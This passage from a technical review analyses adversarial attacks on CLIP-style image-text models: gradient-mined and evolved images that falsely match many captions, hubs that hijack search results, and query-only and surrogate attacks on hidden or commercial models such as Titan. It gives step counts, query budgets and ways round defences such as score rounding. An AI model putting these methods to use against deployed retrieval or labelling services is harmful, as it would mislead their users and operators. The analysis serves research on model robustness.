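| 1 | 0.57 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 100% |
| 16 | 0.96 | 100% |

Photographs paired with their true labels score 0.29 on average. An invisible change of one step in 255 therefore produces about twice the score of a real match. Scores on AudioCLIP were lower but followed the same pattern, with 0.36 for a one-step change and 0.14 for true pairs.

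With a bound of 16, an illusion reaches a similarity of 0.96 with its caption. The hub averaged 0.392 over its queries, mostly because the highest possible average is only 0.454.

The hub also ends up farther from its target than the illusion does. Its cosine with the text centre is about 0.86, and illusions come that close to a single caption with a bound of only 4. This may be because the illusions had 7,500 steps and the hubs only 1,000, or because the text centre is harder for an image to reach than the embedding of an ordinary caption.

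Against a search engine, an illusion is a threat to one query and its close relatives.

### FoCLIP

The most ambitious claims for gradient descent come from Chen and colleagues, whose method FoCLIP is meant to combine higher scores with a picture that still looks good. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\bar s+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_n)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}}.$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average score, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights (this $\alpha$ is not the step size in PGD), and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}}$ measures how far pixel values stray outside a permitted range.

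The variance term changes how much each caption counts in a step. Differentiating the first two parts gives caption $k$ the weight

$$\frac1n\big(1-2\alpha(s_k-\bar s)\big).$$

With $\alpha=0$, all captions count equally, as in the plain average. With $\alpha=5$, a caption that scores 0.1 below the average counts double, and one that scores 0.1 above it doesn't count. Descent lowers the score of any caption more than 0.1 above the average. Chen's group don't give the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that they used.

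For the painting titles, they attacked the same version of CLIP as Freiberger's group. They started from a painting of sunflowers and ran 1,000 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 7, then up to 50,000 more at 0.1. They claim average gains of 42.7% on the titles and 27.3% on sets of 25 to 100 ImageNet classes. The highest score they report for a title is 0.709, for the *Mona Lisa*.

They don't say clearly what the 42.7% gain is measured against. One of their images averages nearly 0.66 on the titles. That is about 43% above the 0.46 that Freiberger's PGD image averages, so the PGD image is probably the baseline. The gain over Freiberger's SGD image, which averages 0.54, is about 22%.

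An improvement of 22% would still be substantial, but the two penalties are an unlikely source of it. Adding a penalty to a loss can't raise the highest average score that an image could reach, only help the optimiser get nearer to it. The simpler explanations are that FoCLIP maximises the average, which is also the number the researchers compare, and that they tuned the learning rate and allowed up to fifty times as many steps. In their ImageNet tests, FoCLIP also beat SGD when both ran for 1,000 steps, so the extra steps don't fully explain the improvement. They tested versions without one or both penalties, but present the results only as a chart of average scores with sample images.

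The claim about image quality is weaker. PGD guarantees that no pixel moves more than $\epsilon$ from the original, whereas FoCLIP's pixel penalty does not compare the image with the original. Chen's group chose a range of about 0 to 1, which on the usual scale runs from black to full brightness, so pure noise satisfies the penalty as well as the sunflower painting does. If the finished image still resembles the painting, that is because descent started from the painting and stopped before moving too far away.

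Chen and colleagues also judged the quality by eye and did not measure how much the picture had changed. They say the clearest image came from a narrower range, −0.06 to 0.55. It averaged 0.32, about what a genuine painting scores for its own title. They describe the image that averages nearly 0.66 as not much less clear.

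## Searching a generator's latent space when the weights are hidden

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still change an image at random, submit it and keep the change if the score rises. Evolutionary search refines this idea, but it works badly on raw pixels because there are so many of them. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random step typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt n$ with the direction that raises the score fastest. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels consists of 338,688 numbers, so the cosine is about 0.0017, and a random step raises or lowers the score by about 1/580 as much as a gradient step of the same length would raise it.

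According to *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016), a well-tuned evolutionary search adjusting $n$ numbers needs about $n$ trials to get 1.28 times closer to the bottom of a smooth round bowl, the simplest test problem. Halving the distance therefore takes about $2.8n$ trials. That is 940,000 images for the raw pixels, but fewer than 20,000 if the search adjusts only 7,056 numbers, and fewer than 300 if it adjusts 100. Real searches take longer because the CLIP score is not a smooth bowl, but the number of dimensions matters in the same way.

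Evolving pixels directly can work when the images are small. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) mentions a genetic algorithm that succeeded over 60% of the time on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels and have only 3,072 color values each. Fooling a classifier also takes only one wrong label, whereas a fooling master image has to match many captions.

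### Fingerprints from a hundred numbers

Bontrager and colleagues avoided the problem by using an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the input of an image generator instead of the image itself, a method they called latent variable evolution (LVE). Their generator was half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to draw images from random numbers while a second learns to tell those images from real ones. After training, the generator turned any list of 100 random numbers, called latent variables, into an image that looked like part of a fingerprint.

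The generator turned each candidate list into a fingerprint image, which VeriFinger, a commercial matcher, compared with the prints on file. The candidate's fitness was the number of people it matched. Each person had 12 partial prints on file, much as a phone stores several readings of one finger, and a match with any of them counted. The researchers ran the search for three days per print on 360 people and tested the result on another 360.

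They evolved a separate print for each setting of the matcher. The print for the setting that allows one false match in a hundred comparisons matched 276 of the 360 people. The print for one in a thousand matched 81 (22.5%), and the print for one in ten thousand matched 4. An earlier method, which searched over lists of ridge endings and branchings without drawing an image, matched 6.6% of people at the one-in-a-thousand setting but did slightly better than LVE at the strictest.

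The 12 prints stored per person explain part of the success. An ordinary print with a 0.1% chance of matching a given stored print has up to a 1.2% chance of matching at least one of 12. The evolved print therefore matched at least 19 times as often as an ordinary print would, not 225 times as a comparison with 0.1% would suggest.

This correction matters more for two matchers that weren't used to optimise the prints. At the one-in-a-thousand setting, a print evolved for phone-type sensors matched 2.8% of people on Bozorth3 and 3.6% on Innovatrics. Bontrager and colleagues describe the Bozorth3 result as around 30 times better than an average fingerprint. They seem to have divided 2.8% by 0.1%, but after allowing for the 12 chances, the print could be only 2.3 times better. A print from a second generator, trained on inked fingerprints, matched 23% of people on Bozorth3 but only 0.8% on Innovatrics,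 which may be no better than chance.

### From fingerprints to any image

To attack CLIP, Freiberger and colleagues needed a generator that could produce more than fingerprints, so they took one from Stable Diffusion V1, a public text-to-image system. Stable Diffusion works on compressed images. Its autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that reduces each block of 8 by 8 pixels to 4 numbers and a decoder that turns the numbers back into pixels. Normally, a diffusion process starts from noise and gradually produces numbers that fit the user's prompt. Freiberger's group left that process out and used only the decoder.

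Four latent numbers replace the 192 values in each block of 8 by 8 colour pixels, a 48-fold reduction. An image of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 42 × 42 × 4 = 7,056 numbers, and one of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 3,136. In an early version of the work, the researchers generated images of 512 by 512 pixels for a model that takes 336 by 336, so they had to search 16,384 dimensions. Generating images at the model's input size cuts the number of dimensions by more than half.

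The search for an image that matches ten painting titles goes like this:

1. The program draws a random starting point, with each of the 7,056 numbers coming from a standard normal distribution.
2. The optimiser, CMA-ES, proposes about 31 candidates scattered around the current point.
3. The decoder turns each candidate into an image.
4. CLIP scores each image against all ten titles.
5. For each candidate, the program keeps only the lowest of the ten scores.
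6. CMA-ES receives these 31 numbers and uses them to decide where to sample next. Steps 2 to 6 then repeat 18,000 times.

CMA-ES uses the same objective as gradient descent but behaves differently when captions tie for the lowest score. Gradient descent raises one caption's score at a time and goes back and forth between the tied captions. CMA-ES ranks whole candidates, so a candidate that slightly raises two tied scores ranks above one that raises the first a lot and lowers the second.

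Candidates that raise every tied caption become rarer as more captions tie. If ten captions tied and reacted to random changes independently, only one change in 1,024 would raise all ten, and each round has 31 candidates. The search can still make progress when no single candidate is an improvement, because it averages the steps of the best candidates. Averaging keeps what these steps have in common and cancels much of the rest.

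### How the decoder helps and limits the search

The decoder reduces the number of dimensions and makes each random change more useful. Changing a latent number alters the colour or texture of a whole patch, whereas changing pixels independently adds faint static whose effects on the embedding mostly cancel out. The decoder also runs on the attacker's computer, so using it requires no queries.

The decoder's output depends on only 7,056 numbers, while an image has 338,688, so the search can't reach most images. The highest-scoring images are unlikely to be among those the decoder can produce. Freiberger's group give this as one reason, along with the missing gradients, why LVE scored lower than their gradient methods, although its image still outscored all ten paintings. The restriction may have one advantage, because the LVE image held up better than the gradient-mined images when the researchers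 blurred parts of it. They attribute this to its grainier, higher-contrast patterns.

The autoencoder's decoder does not keep the result looking natural, because it learns only to restore images that the encoder has compressed. Random numbers fed to it produce something like noise. The search starts from such an image, and the finished image is unrecognisable too. In the fingerprint study, by contrast, the generator had learned to turn random numbers into fingerprints, so nearly every candidate looked like one.

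A generator that normally produces natural images can still produce unnatural ones, because evolution can search outside the range of inputs that the generator saw in training. Some of the prints by Bontrager and colleagues had latent values averaging more than three standard deviations outside that range and were visibly distorted, although the matcher still recognised them as fingerprints. An attacker who wants a picture that passes for a photograph would have to limit the search with a bound or a penalty.

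### One generation of CMA-ES

CMA-ES stands for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It describes the cloud from which it draws candidates with a centre $m$, a step size $\sigma$ that sets the overall width, and a covariance matrix $C$ that sets the shape. Each candidate is

$$x_k = m+\sigma y_k,\qquad y_k\sim\mathcal N(0,C),$$

that is, the centre plus a random step. After scoring the candidates, the program moves the centre and adjusts the width and shape.

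The following example has only two latent numbers. The search starts at $m=(0,0)$ with $\sigma=1$ and a round cloud, so $C$ is the identity matrix. Hansen recommends $4+3\ln n$ candidates, with the logarithmic part rounded down, which gives six when $n=2$. Suppose that they come out as follows:

| Candidate | Lowest CLIP score | Share in the new centre |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 1.5) | 0.19 | 64% |
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.17 | 28% |
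| (0.0, 1.0) | 0.16 | 8% |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0 |
| (0.5, −1.0) | 0.13 | 0 |
| (−1.0, −1.0) | 0.11 | 0 |

**Moving the centre.** The program sorts the candidates and averages the best half, giving more influence to those at the top. The shares in the table follow from Hansen's default formula. The new centre is

$$0.64\,(1.0,1.5)+0.28\,(1.0,0.5)+0.08\,(0.0,1.0)=(0.92,\,1.18).$$

**Adjusting the step size.** The program keeps a running sum of the centre's moves, in which older moves gradually fade. If the moves keep pointing in similar directions, the sum grows longer than it would on a random walk, and larger steps would cover the same ground faster. If the moves cancel each other out, the search is probably overshooting and needs smaller steps. In the example there has been only one move, a long one. The sum is 1.77 long, compared with an expected 1.25 for random moves, so the default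 formula raises the step size $\sigma$ from 1 to 1.14.

**Adapting the shape.** The program then stretches the cloud along directions that have paid off. It does this by adding terms of the form $yy^{\mathsf T}$, a matrix that makes steps along $y$ more likely, both for the successful candidates and for a second running sum of moves. It also subtracts a little in the directions of the worst candidates. With the default settings, the new matrix is

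$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1.10&0.34\\0.34&1.23\end{pmatrix}.$$

Because the off-diagonal entry is now 0.34, a candidate with a high first number tends to have a high second number too. The round cloud has become an ellipse whose long axis points almost exactly in the direction the centre moved. This and the larger step size make the next cloud about 40% wider along that axis and only about 3% wider across it.

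Each of these updates uses only the order of the scores, not their size. If the first candidate had scored 0.40 instead of 0.19, the new centre, step size and matrix would all be the same. One extreme score therefore can't disrupt the search, and the attacker doesn't need to know the scale a service uses for its scores.

### The covariance matrix at full size

At 7,056 dimensions, $C$ has nearly 25 million different entries. Storing the whole matrix takes about 400 megabytes, which is manageable. The time to draw each candidate grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Hansen's formula for this overhead on a 2.5 GHz Pentium 4, an old desktop processor, gives 1.5 seconds per candidate, or about ten days for a full run. A modern machine would need much less time. For the 338,688 numbers of the raw image, the same formula gives nearly an hour per candidate, and the matrix would take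 up more than 900 gigabytes.

Learning the matrix is a bigger problem than storing it. The program has to estimate 25 million numbers from only about 31 candidates per generation, so Hansen's default settings update the matrix very slowly. At this size, the matrix reflects an average over roughly the last 3.6 million generations. The search for the painting titles lasted 18,000 generations, 0.5% of that. If Freiberger's group kept the other default settings, the cloud of candidates must have stayed almost round in most directions until the end.

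The method might still have learned a few directions, because its running sum of moves amplifies any direction the centre keeps moving in. Hansen notes that when only one direction stands out, the number of candidates needed to learn it grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$. But most of the progress probably came from moving the centre and controlling the step size. A simpler evolution strategy that always draws from a round cloud might have found an image nearly as good without the matrix.

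### Half a million images

These are the sizes of the two kinds of search that Freiberger and colleagues ran:

| | Ten painting titles | 25 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Latent numbers | 7,056 | 3,136 |
| Candidates per generation | 31 | 28 |
| Generations | 18,000 | 50,000 |
| Images scored | 558,000 | 1.4 million |
| Image-caption scores | 5.6 million | 35 million |

The 31 in the first column comes from rounding the result of the population formula to the nearest whole number. Hansen's version rounds down to 30, which would make the total 540,000.

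The last two rows apply to different attackers. If a service returns embedding vectors, the attacker needs 558,000 queries for the whole search. If it charges for each image-caption score, the attacker pays for 5.6 million scores. The gap widens with longer lists of captions. The researchers also mined images for 100 ImageNet classes with 50,000 generations, which takes 140 million scores but only 1.4 million vectors.

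Time is less of a constraint than you might expect from these totals. The candidates within a generation don't depend on each other, so an attacker can submit them all at once. Only the generations have to run in sequence. If a service takes half a second to answer a batch, 18,000 generations take two and a half hours and 50,000 take about seven. If it accepts only one image per second, the same searches would take more than six days and more than sixteen days.

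The totals are also higher than an attacker needs, because Freiberger's group fixed the number of generations in advance. An attacker could stop as soon as the image outscores the genuine painting for every title.

### How black-box the search is

The algorithm uses no gradients or other information from inside the model, so it would run the same way against a model on somebody else's server. But Freiberger and colleagues tested it on public versions of CLIP, which they treated as black boxes. Anyone attacking those models would use gradients. The experiments show that the search can succeed without them, but they don't show that it can fool a real service.

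A real service could make this search harder. It may limit the number of queries, detect thousands of similar noisy images from one account, or compress images before scoring them. It may also round its scores. A noise image scores 0.13 to 0.18 for the painting titles, and the search raised the lowest score to above 0.33 over 18,000 generations, an average gain of about 0.00001 per generation. The candidates within one generation probably differ by more than that, but rounding to two decimals could still leave many of them tied, and CMA-ES can't rank tied candidates.

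A service that reveals only the order of results for each caption isn't enough for this search. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of candidates, but that ranking depends on each candidate's lowest score, and finding the lowest score means comparing scores across captions. Suppose candidate A scores 0.20 and 0.10 for two captions, and candidate B scores 0.15 and 0.12. A comes first for one caption and B for the other, so the two orders don't show that B has the better minimum (0.12 against 0.10). The search still works if the service multiplies every score by 2.5, but not if it returns softmax probabilities, which don't show how high the scores are.

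The fingerprint search worked with yes-or-no answers because its fitness was a count of matches. The equivalent for CLIP would be to count the captions for which a candidate scores higher than the genuine images. This would probably fail at the start, because a noise image and all its neighbours score so far below the paintings that every candidate's count would be zero.

The fingerprint search had a better starting point. Even before evolution, its generated prints produced false matches twice as often as real prints did. At the one-in-a-thousand setting, a typical generated print could match up to eight or nine of 360 people, which gave the search a count to improve on. At one in ten thousand, it would match one person at most, which may be part of why the search did so poorly at that setting.

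*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (Duwe, 2026) presents a variant of CMA-ES that is selective about which queries it makes, for use on networks that return only a label. It fits 80% more generations into the same query budget, so each generation uses about 44% fewer queries. The same saving would reduce the search against CLIP from 558,000 images to about 310,000, but it may not carry over, because making a classifier give one wrong answer is a different task from raising the worst of ten scores.

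### Cheaper searches

Other recent work suggests ways to make latent search more efficient, although none of it searches for fooling master images. One approach is to simplify the optimiser. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* attacks ordinary image classifiers by searching a generator's latent space with simple variation operators and fitness functions that can be adapted to the task. If an optimiser can hardly adapt a full covariance matrix in the time available at 7,056 dimensions, a method without one may perform almost as well. It would save computing time, but it is unclear whether it would also need fewer queries.

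*Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) introduces a version of CLIP that scores a generator's compressed numbers directly, so drafts can be checked without decoding them into pixels. But Latent-CLIP is a separate model with its own weights, and an attacker still has to give the hidden model a finished image to get each score. Latent-CLIP could help the attacker only as a stand-in for the hidden model.

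Several groups have also put evolutionary search inside the diffusion process, which Freiberger's group left out. *Seek and You Shall Fold* (2025) lists four such methods from 2025, all for controlling or improving generated images or video. In *Evolvable Conditional Diffusion* (2025), the program draws several samples around the diffusion model's prediction at each denoising step, ranks them by score, and uses the ranks to shift the prediction towards the better samples. An attacker could score the samples with CLIP and treat the lowest score as the best.

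The result would probably look more natural than an LVE image, because each denoising step pulls the picture back towards the images on which the diffusion model was trained. But if Freiberger and colleagues are right that a fooling master image has to lie far from natural images, staying close to them could prevent the method from finding one.

*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026), the closest recent search against CLIP itself, changes pixels directly instead of searching a latent space. It compares three ways of mutating an image against the small ViT-B/32 version, using ten class captions and 3,000 steps, and limits the change to any pixel to 8 or 16 levels out of 255. It attacks CLIP as a classifier, so an image succeeds once a single wrong caption outscores the right one. We therefore can't tell from the results how many queries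 it would take to find an image that matches all ten captions.

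## Surrogate models and direct queries

Besides running an evolutionary search, an attacker who sees a hidden model's scores can use them to estimate the gradient, or change random blocks of pixels and keep the changes that help. An attacker who sees no output can run gradient descent on a public surrogate model and hope that the resulting image also fools the hidden one.

### Estimating the gradient

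To find out how the score depends on one colour value, the attacker raises that value by a small amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{s(x+h\,e_i,\,c)-s(x-h\,e_i,\,c)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ is an image that is 1 at the $i$-th colour value and 0 everywhere else. The estimate is accurate, but it takes two queries per colour value, or 677,376 queries for one gradient of a 336-by-336 image. A PGD run of 1,000 steps would take 677 million queries.

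Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut this cost by changing all the values at once. Their program draws $n$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_n$, each a complete image of Gaussian noise, and computes

$$g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[s(x+\sigma u_j,\,c)-s(x-\sigma u_j,\,c)\big]\,u_j,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. Each difference measures the slope along one direction, and the program adds up the directions in proportion to their slopes. Suppose that an image had only two values and that its true gradient were (3, 1). Along the direction (1, 1) the slope is 4, which contributes (4, 4). Along (1, −1) the slope is 2, which contributes (2, −2). The average of the two contributions is (3, 1), the true gradient.

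The estimate is poor when there are far fewer directions than colour values. For $n$ directions and $N$ values, its cosine with the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/N}$. Fifty directions and 338,688 values give 0.012, so a step along the estimate gains about 1.2% of what a step along the true gradient would gain. If a full sign step raised the score by 0.34, as in the earlier example, a step along the estimate would raise it by about 0.004, using 100 queries. Repeated steps still make progress because the random errors in successive estimates partly cancel, while the gains add up.

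Ilyas and colleagues used these estimates in PGD against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that returned probabilities. They assigned each of 1,000 photographs a random false label as the target and let no colour value change by more than 5% of its range, about 13 steps out of 255. The attack succeeded for 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries. Inception takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so measuring a single gradient one colour value at a time would have taken 46 times as many queries as the median attack.

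That experiment targeted one label per image. To target many captions at once, the attacker would replace the label's probability with the lowest or the average CLIP score across the captions. Using the lowest score might cause fewer problems here than in exact gradient descent, which alternates between tied captions. Different random changes to the image make different captions score lowest, so the estimate blends the gradients of all the nearly tied captions.

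The method also works on a generator's latent numbers. With 7,056 of them instead of 338,688 colour values, the same fifty directions would give a cosine of 0.084. CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores, but gradient estimation depends on the size of the differences between them, so a service that rounds its scores would distort the estimates.

### Random squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do without gradients altogether. Their method is a random search within a perturbation bound $\epsilon$:

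1. The program covers the photograph with faint vertical stripes, each of which moves its colour values by either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.
2. It picks a square at a random position.
3. For each of the three colours, it chooses $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random and applies that change, measured from the original photograph, to the whole square. With a bound of 16, a pixel whose original red value was 120 now has a red value of 104 or 136.
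4. It submits the image. If the score has improved, the square stays, and otherwise the program restores what was there before.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, with squares that get smaller on a fixed schedule.

The large squares set the rough pattern and the small ones refine it. Every change is as large as the bound allows, for the same reason that PGD uses the sign of the gradient. Squares make each trial more effective than independent noise would, because all the pixels in a square change together. According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), squares also suit networks with convolutional filters, which respond to small patches of neighbouring pixels.

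On ImageNet, the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier method with the same kind of bound. They measured this for attacks that count any wrong label as a success, where they say the advantage is greatest. Moving an image towards a chosen point in embedding space is a different and harder task.

In their study of adversarial hubs, Zhang and colleagues used the Square Attack for that task. They replaced its objective, the probability of a wrong label, with the cosine similarity between the image and the centroid of 100 captions, and allowed 100,000 queries per hub. A service that charges for each caption would charge for 10 million scores per hub.

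### Hubs from surrogates and from queries

A surrogate attack uses ordinary PGD, with every gradient taken from models that the attacker has at home. Zhang's group had four models: ImageBind, AudioCLIP and two versions of OpenCLIP. They treated each in turn as hidden and used the other three together as surrogates. Each surrogate has its own embedding space, so the program embeds the same 100 captions in each and computes a separate centroid $m_i$ for each. It then minimises

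$$-\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}\cos\big(g_i(x),\,m_i\big),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the embedding of the image in surrogate $i$. Averaging over several models favours changes that work in all of them, and such changes are more likely to work in a fourth.

They then added each hub to the hidden model's gallery of 5,000 photographs and ran the 25,000 MS COCO captions as queries:

| Hidden model | Surrogates: hub first | Surrogates: hub in top ten | Queries: hub first | Queries: hub in top ten |
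|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 98.2% | 0.7% | 15.2% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 76.2% | 98.1% | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 23.4% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 22.9% |

Hubs made with surrogate models either worked almost fully or barely worked. Even the failed hubs did better than a randomly chosen photograph, which would come first for 0.02% of the queries, but their 0.1% is only 25 queries.

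The 100,000 queries had a modest effect on every model. On ImageBind, the resulting hubs ranked first for about 175 captions on average, compared with 102 for the most frequent natural hub. Their success varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points around a mean of 0.7%, so a few hubs probably account for most of the first places. The top-ten figures are more worrying for a search engine whose users look through a page of results.

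Queries worked better on AudioCLIP and the ResNet-50 version of OpenCLIP. Both have convolutional image encoders, which may be more sensitive to the squares. The ResNet-50 version might also be easier to fool in general, since it was the easiest of the four models to attack with gradient descent, but AudioCLIP was the hardest.

### Why related models decide the outcome

An image that fools one model will fool another if the second model responds to the same faint patterns. Two copies of a network respond identically, and fine-tuning one copy changes its responses gradually. Two networks that started from different random weights and process pixels differently can agree on what ordinary photographs show but respond differently to a pattern that never occurs in photographs.

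ImageBind is closely related to the ViT version of OpenCLIP because it added further kinds of data to a CLIP model with a ViT image encoder and kept the core of that encoder. Without a hub, the two models find the right photograph almost equally often, which suggests that they are almost the same network for images and text. When either was the hidden model, the other was among the surrogates, so the attacker was close to having the weights. The hub lost only about eight points compared with the white-box attack as a result.

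Another test by Zhang's group supports this. Hubs built on ImageBind alone for narrower sets of captions worked about as well on OpenCLIP as on ImageBind. They ranked first for 100% of the captions in a cluster on both models, and for 26.1% of the captions containing a chosen word on OpenCLIP, compared with 28.6% on ImageBind.

The earlier study of illusions, which moves each image towards a single caption, shows the division more cleanly because it tests single surrogates. Zhang and colleagues mined images on one model with a bound of 16 and counted how often a second model assigned the false label:

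- Images mined on OpenCLIP's ViT fooled ImageBind in 100% of cases, AudioCLIP in 1% and OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 in none.
- Images mined on OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 fooled AudioCLIP in 88% of cases and neither of the two ViT models.

AudioCLIP started from a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, so the images transferred only between models of the same family. Images made using both versions of OpenCLIP together as surrogates fooled ImageBind in 100% of cases and AudioCLIP in 90%. One image can therefore fool both families if the surrogates include a model from each.

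But model family alone doesn't explain whether the hubs transfer. When AudioCLIP was the hidden model, the three surrogates included its relative, OpenCLIP's ResNet-50, yet the hubs ranked first for only 0.2% of queries. They also failed when the two models swapped roles. Zhang's group attributed the failure to a difference in architecture, but that doesn't fit the models in their own ensembles.

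Other differences may have contributed. The two ViT models together carried two thirds of the weight in the objective, and they are so similar that a change that helps one helps the other, so the search may have favored them. AudioCLIP is also less closely related to OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 than ImageBind is to OpenCLIP's ViT. Without a hub, the two ResNet models differ much more than the two ViT models in how often they find the right photograph. In the study of illusions, images did not transfer at all to the final version of AudioCLIP, only to a partly trained version that had changed less from CLIP.

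The third difference is that a hub has to meet a higher standard of success. An illusion only has to match one false label better than it matches the others, while a hub has to outscore the best of 5,000 photographs for each query. Zhang's group found that the failed hubs moved towards the centroid in the hidden model, but not far enough to outscore the photographs. Using the ResNet-50 alone as a surrogate for AudioCLIP would show how much the other two models interfered, but the researchers left out their results for single surrogates because ensembles worked better.

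### Why queries can fool a classifier but barely make a hub

Using only queries, Zhang's group created illusions with the Square Attack and a bound of 16. ImageBind assigned the false label to 98% of the images after an average of 18,942 queries, and AudioCLIP did so for 100% after an average of 4,112. But with up to 100,000 queries, the same method produced hubs that came first for 0.7% and 4.6% of captions.

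The cosine similarities explain most of this gap. The researchers usually stopped a search as soon as the classifier gave the false label. At that point, the images for ImageBind had an average cosine of 0.26 with the false label, slightly less than the 0.29 of true pairs. When the searches ran for the full 100,000 queries, the cosine reached 0.37, compared with 0.96 for gradient descent with the same bound.

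A cosine of 0.37 with a single caption is more than a true match gets. A hub's average similarity to the queries, however, is only 0.454 times its cosine with the text centre. If the search got as close to the centre as it did to a single caption, the hub would average

$$0.37\times0.454\approx0.17,$$

well below the 0.311 of true image-caption pairs. To match that average, it would need a cosine of about 0.69 with the centre. A search that gets less than halfway to its target can therefore win one label and still lose nearly every query.

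The search for illusions also had an advantage that a hub can't use, because its objective penalised similarity to other labels as well as rewarding similarity to the false one. (A sign in the printed formula would make it reward both, presumably by mistake.) The classifier picks the label with the highest score, so lowering the other scores works as well as raising the false label's score. A fooling master image has to score highly for all its captions, so the attacker can't benefit from lowering any of their scores.

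### Starting the queries from a surrogate's image

A hybrid attack first uses surrogate models to find an image, then refines it with queries to the hidden model. Even if the initial image fails to fool the hidden model, it may be closer to the target than the original photograph, which leaves a smaller gap to close with queries.

Zhang's group tried this on Titan, an embedding model that Amazon offers as a paid service without publishing its weights. They used 50 photographs, each with a randomly chosen false label:

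| Attack on Titan | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 30% | 20,919 |
| Surrogates, then queries | 42% | 18,019 |

Images made with the surrogates alone fooled Titan in 3% of cases. Fifty images can't yield exactly 3%, so that figure presumably comes from a different sample.

The test shows that an attacker can fool a commercial embedding model without its weights, at least for one caption at a time. It is weaker evidence that the hybrid is better, because the difference between 42% and 30% of 50 images is only six images, which chance could easily produce.

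The average query counts probably cover only the successful searches. Each search could use up to 100,000 queries, and 35 failures at that limit would have raised the first row's average above 70,000. If every failed search used all 100,000 queries, the searches used about 254,000 queries per success without surrogates and 156,000 with them.

Zhang's group suggest that Titan may derive partly from CLIP, or that the hybrid may work on unrelated models. The direct transfer rate of 3% isn't enough to tell which is true. They didn't test the hybrid on hubs, but they name this as future work. The ResNet-50 version of OpenCLIP would be a good first test, since surrogates alone achieved 0.1% there and queries alone 5.0%.

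Surrogates alone have done better against some commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) optimized images against several CLIP models at once, so that a commercial model would describe a different picture from the one a person sees. With a bound of 16, the success rate, as judged by another language model, ranged from about 60% on the most resistant models to nearly 100% on the least resistant. With a bound of 4, every attack they tested was weak on the most resistant models.

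The method averages the gradient over several random crops of the image at each step. In transformer encoders, shifting a picture by a few pixels changes the gradient sharply, and averaging keeps the part that doesn't depend on the exact position. Each image is optimized to match the content of one target picture, so the results don't show whether an image that matches many captions would transfer as well.

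### When the model shows only its top label

Liu, Zhang and colleagues attacked a large CLIP model that returned only its top-ranked label (*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, 2026). Any wrong label counted as a success. A label doesn't directly show progress, so their program measures progress by how much it must change the image to get a wrong label.

The attack starts with a pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each colour value, and moves every value by the same amount $r$ in the direction of its sign. It first finds an $r$ large enough to change the label. It then flips the signs of whole groups of values, keeping a flip if the label stays wrong at a smaller $r$. The attack succeeds once $r$ falls within the bound, here about 13 steps out of 255. The starting pattern is noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the photograph. Making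 it requires no queries, and it works much better than plain noise.

On 200 photographs of everyday objects, the attack succeeded for 39.5% within 50 queries, 78.5% within 1,000 and 100% within 40,000. With the 40,000-query limit, the median successful attack took 103 queries. The strongest earlier method succeeded for 7.5% of images within 50 queries. Against four commercial image-labelling services, Liu and colleagues succeeded for 75% to 100% of images, with medians of 21 to 23 queries.

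Reaching one particular label takes many more queries. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Inception when it returned only its top label. Their program starts from a picture that already has the desired label and gradually moves it towards the photograph that people are supposed to see, without losing the label. To judge which changes make the label more secure, it adds random noise to many copies of the picture and counts how many keep the label. The attack succeeded for 90% of 100 images but took a median of 2.7 million queries, over 200 times as many as when the classifier returned probabilities.

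Matching many captions at once is even harder. Suppose a photograph scores 0.30 for its own label and 0.26 for the runner-up. To make CLIP mislabel it, the attacker has to shift the difference between the two scores by 0.04, and can do so by lowering the first, raising the second, or both. The attacker can also choose whichever wrong label is nearest. To match the ten painting titles, the attacker has to roughly double all ten scores of a noise image at the same time.

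As with evolutionary search, the top label and the ranking give little guidance until the image starts to rank first for some captions. The search can't start from a successful picture either, because no ordinary photograph ranks first for ten unrelated captions. A hub found using surrogate models could serve as the starting point if it already ranks first for a few of the captions in the hidden system.

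## What is lost without gradients

Freiberger and colleagues used each of their three methods to mine one image for the same ten painting titles on the CLIP version ViT-L/14@336px. SGD and PGD used the model's gradients, while LVE used only its scores.

| Title | Genuine painting | SGD | PGD | LVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mona Lisa* | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| *The Last Supper* | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
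| *The Starry Night* | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
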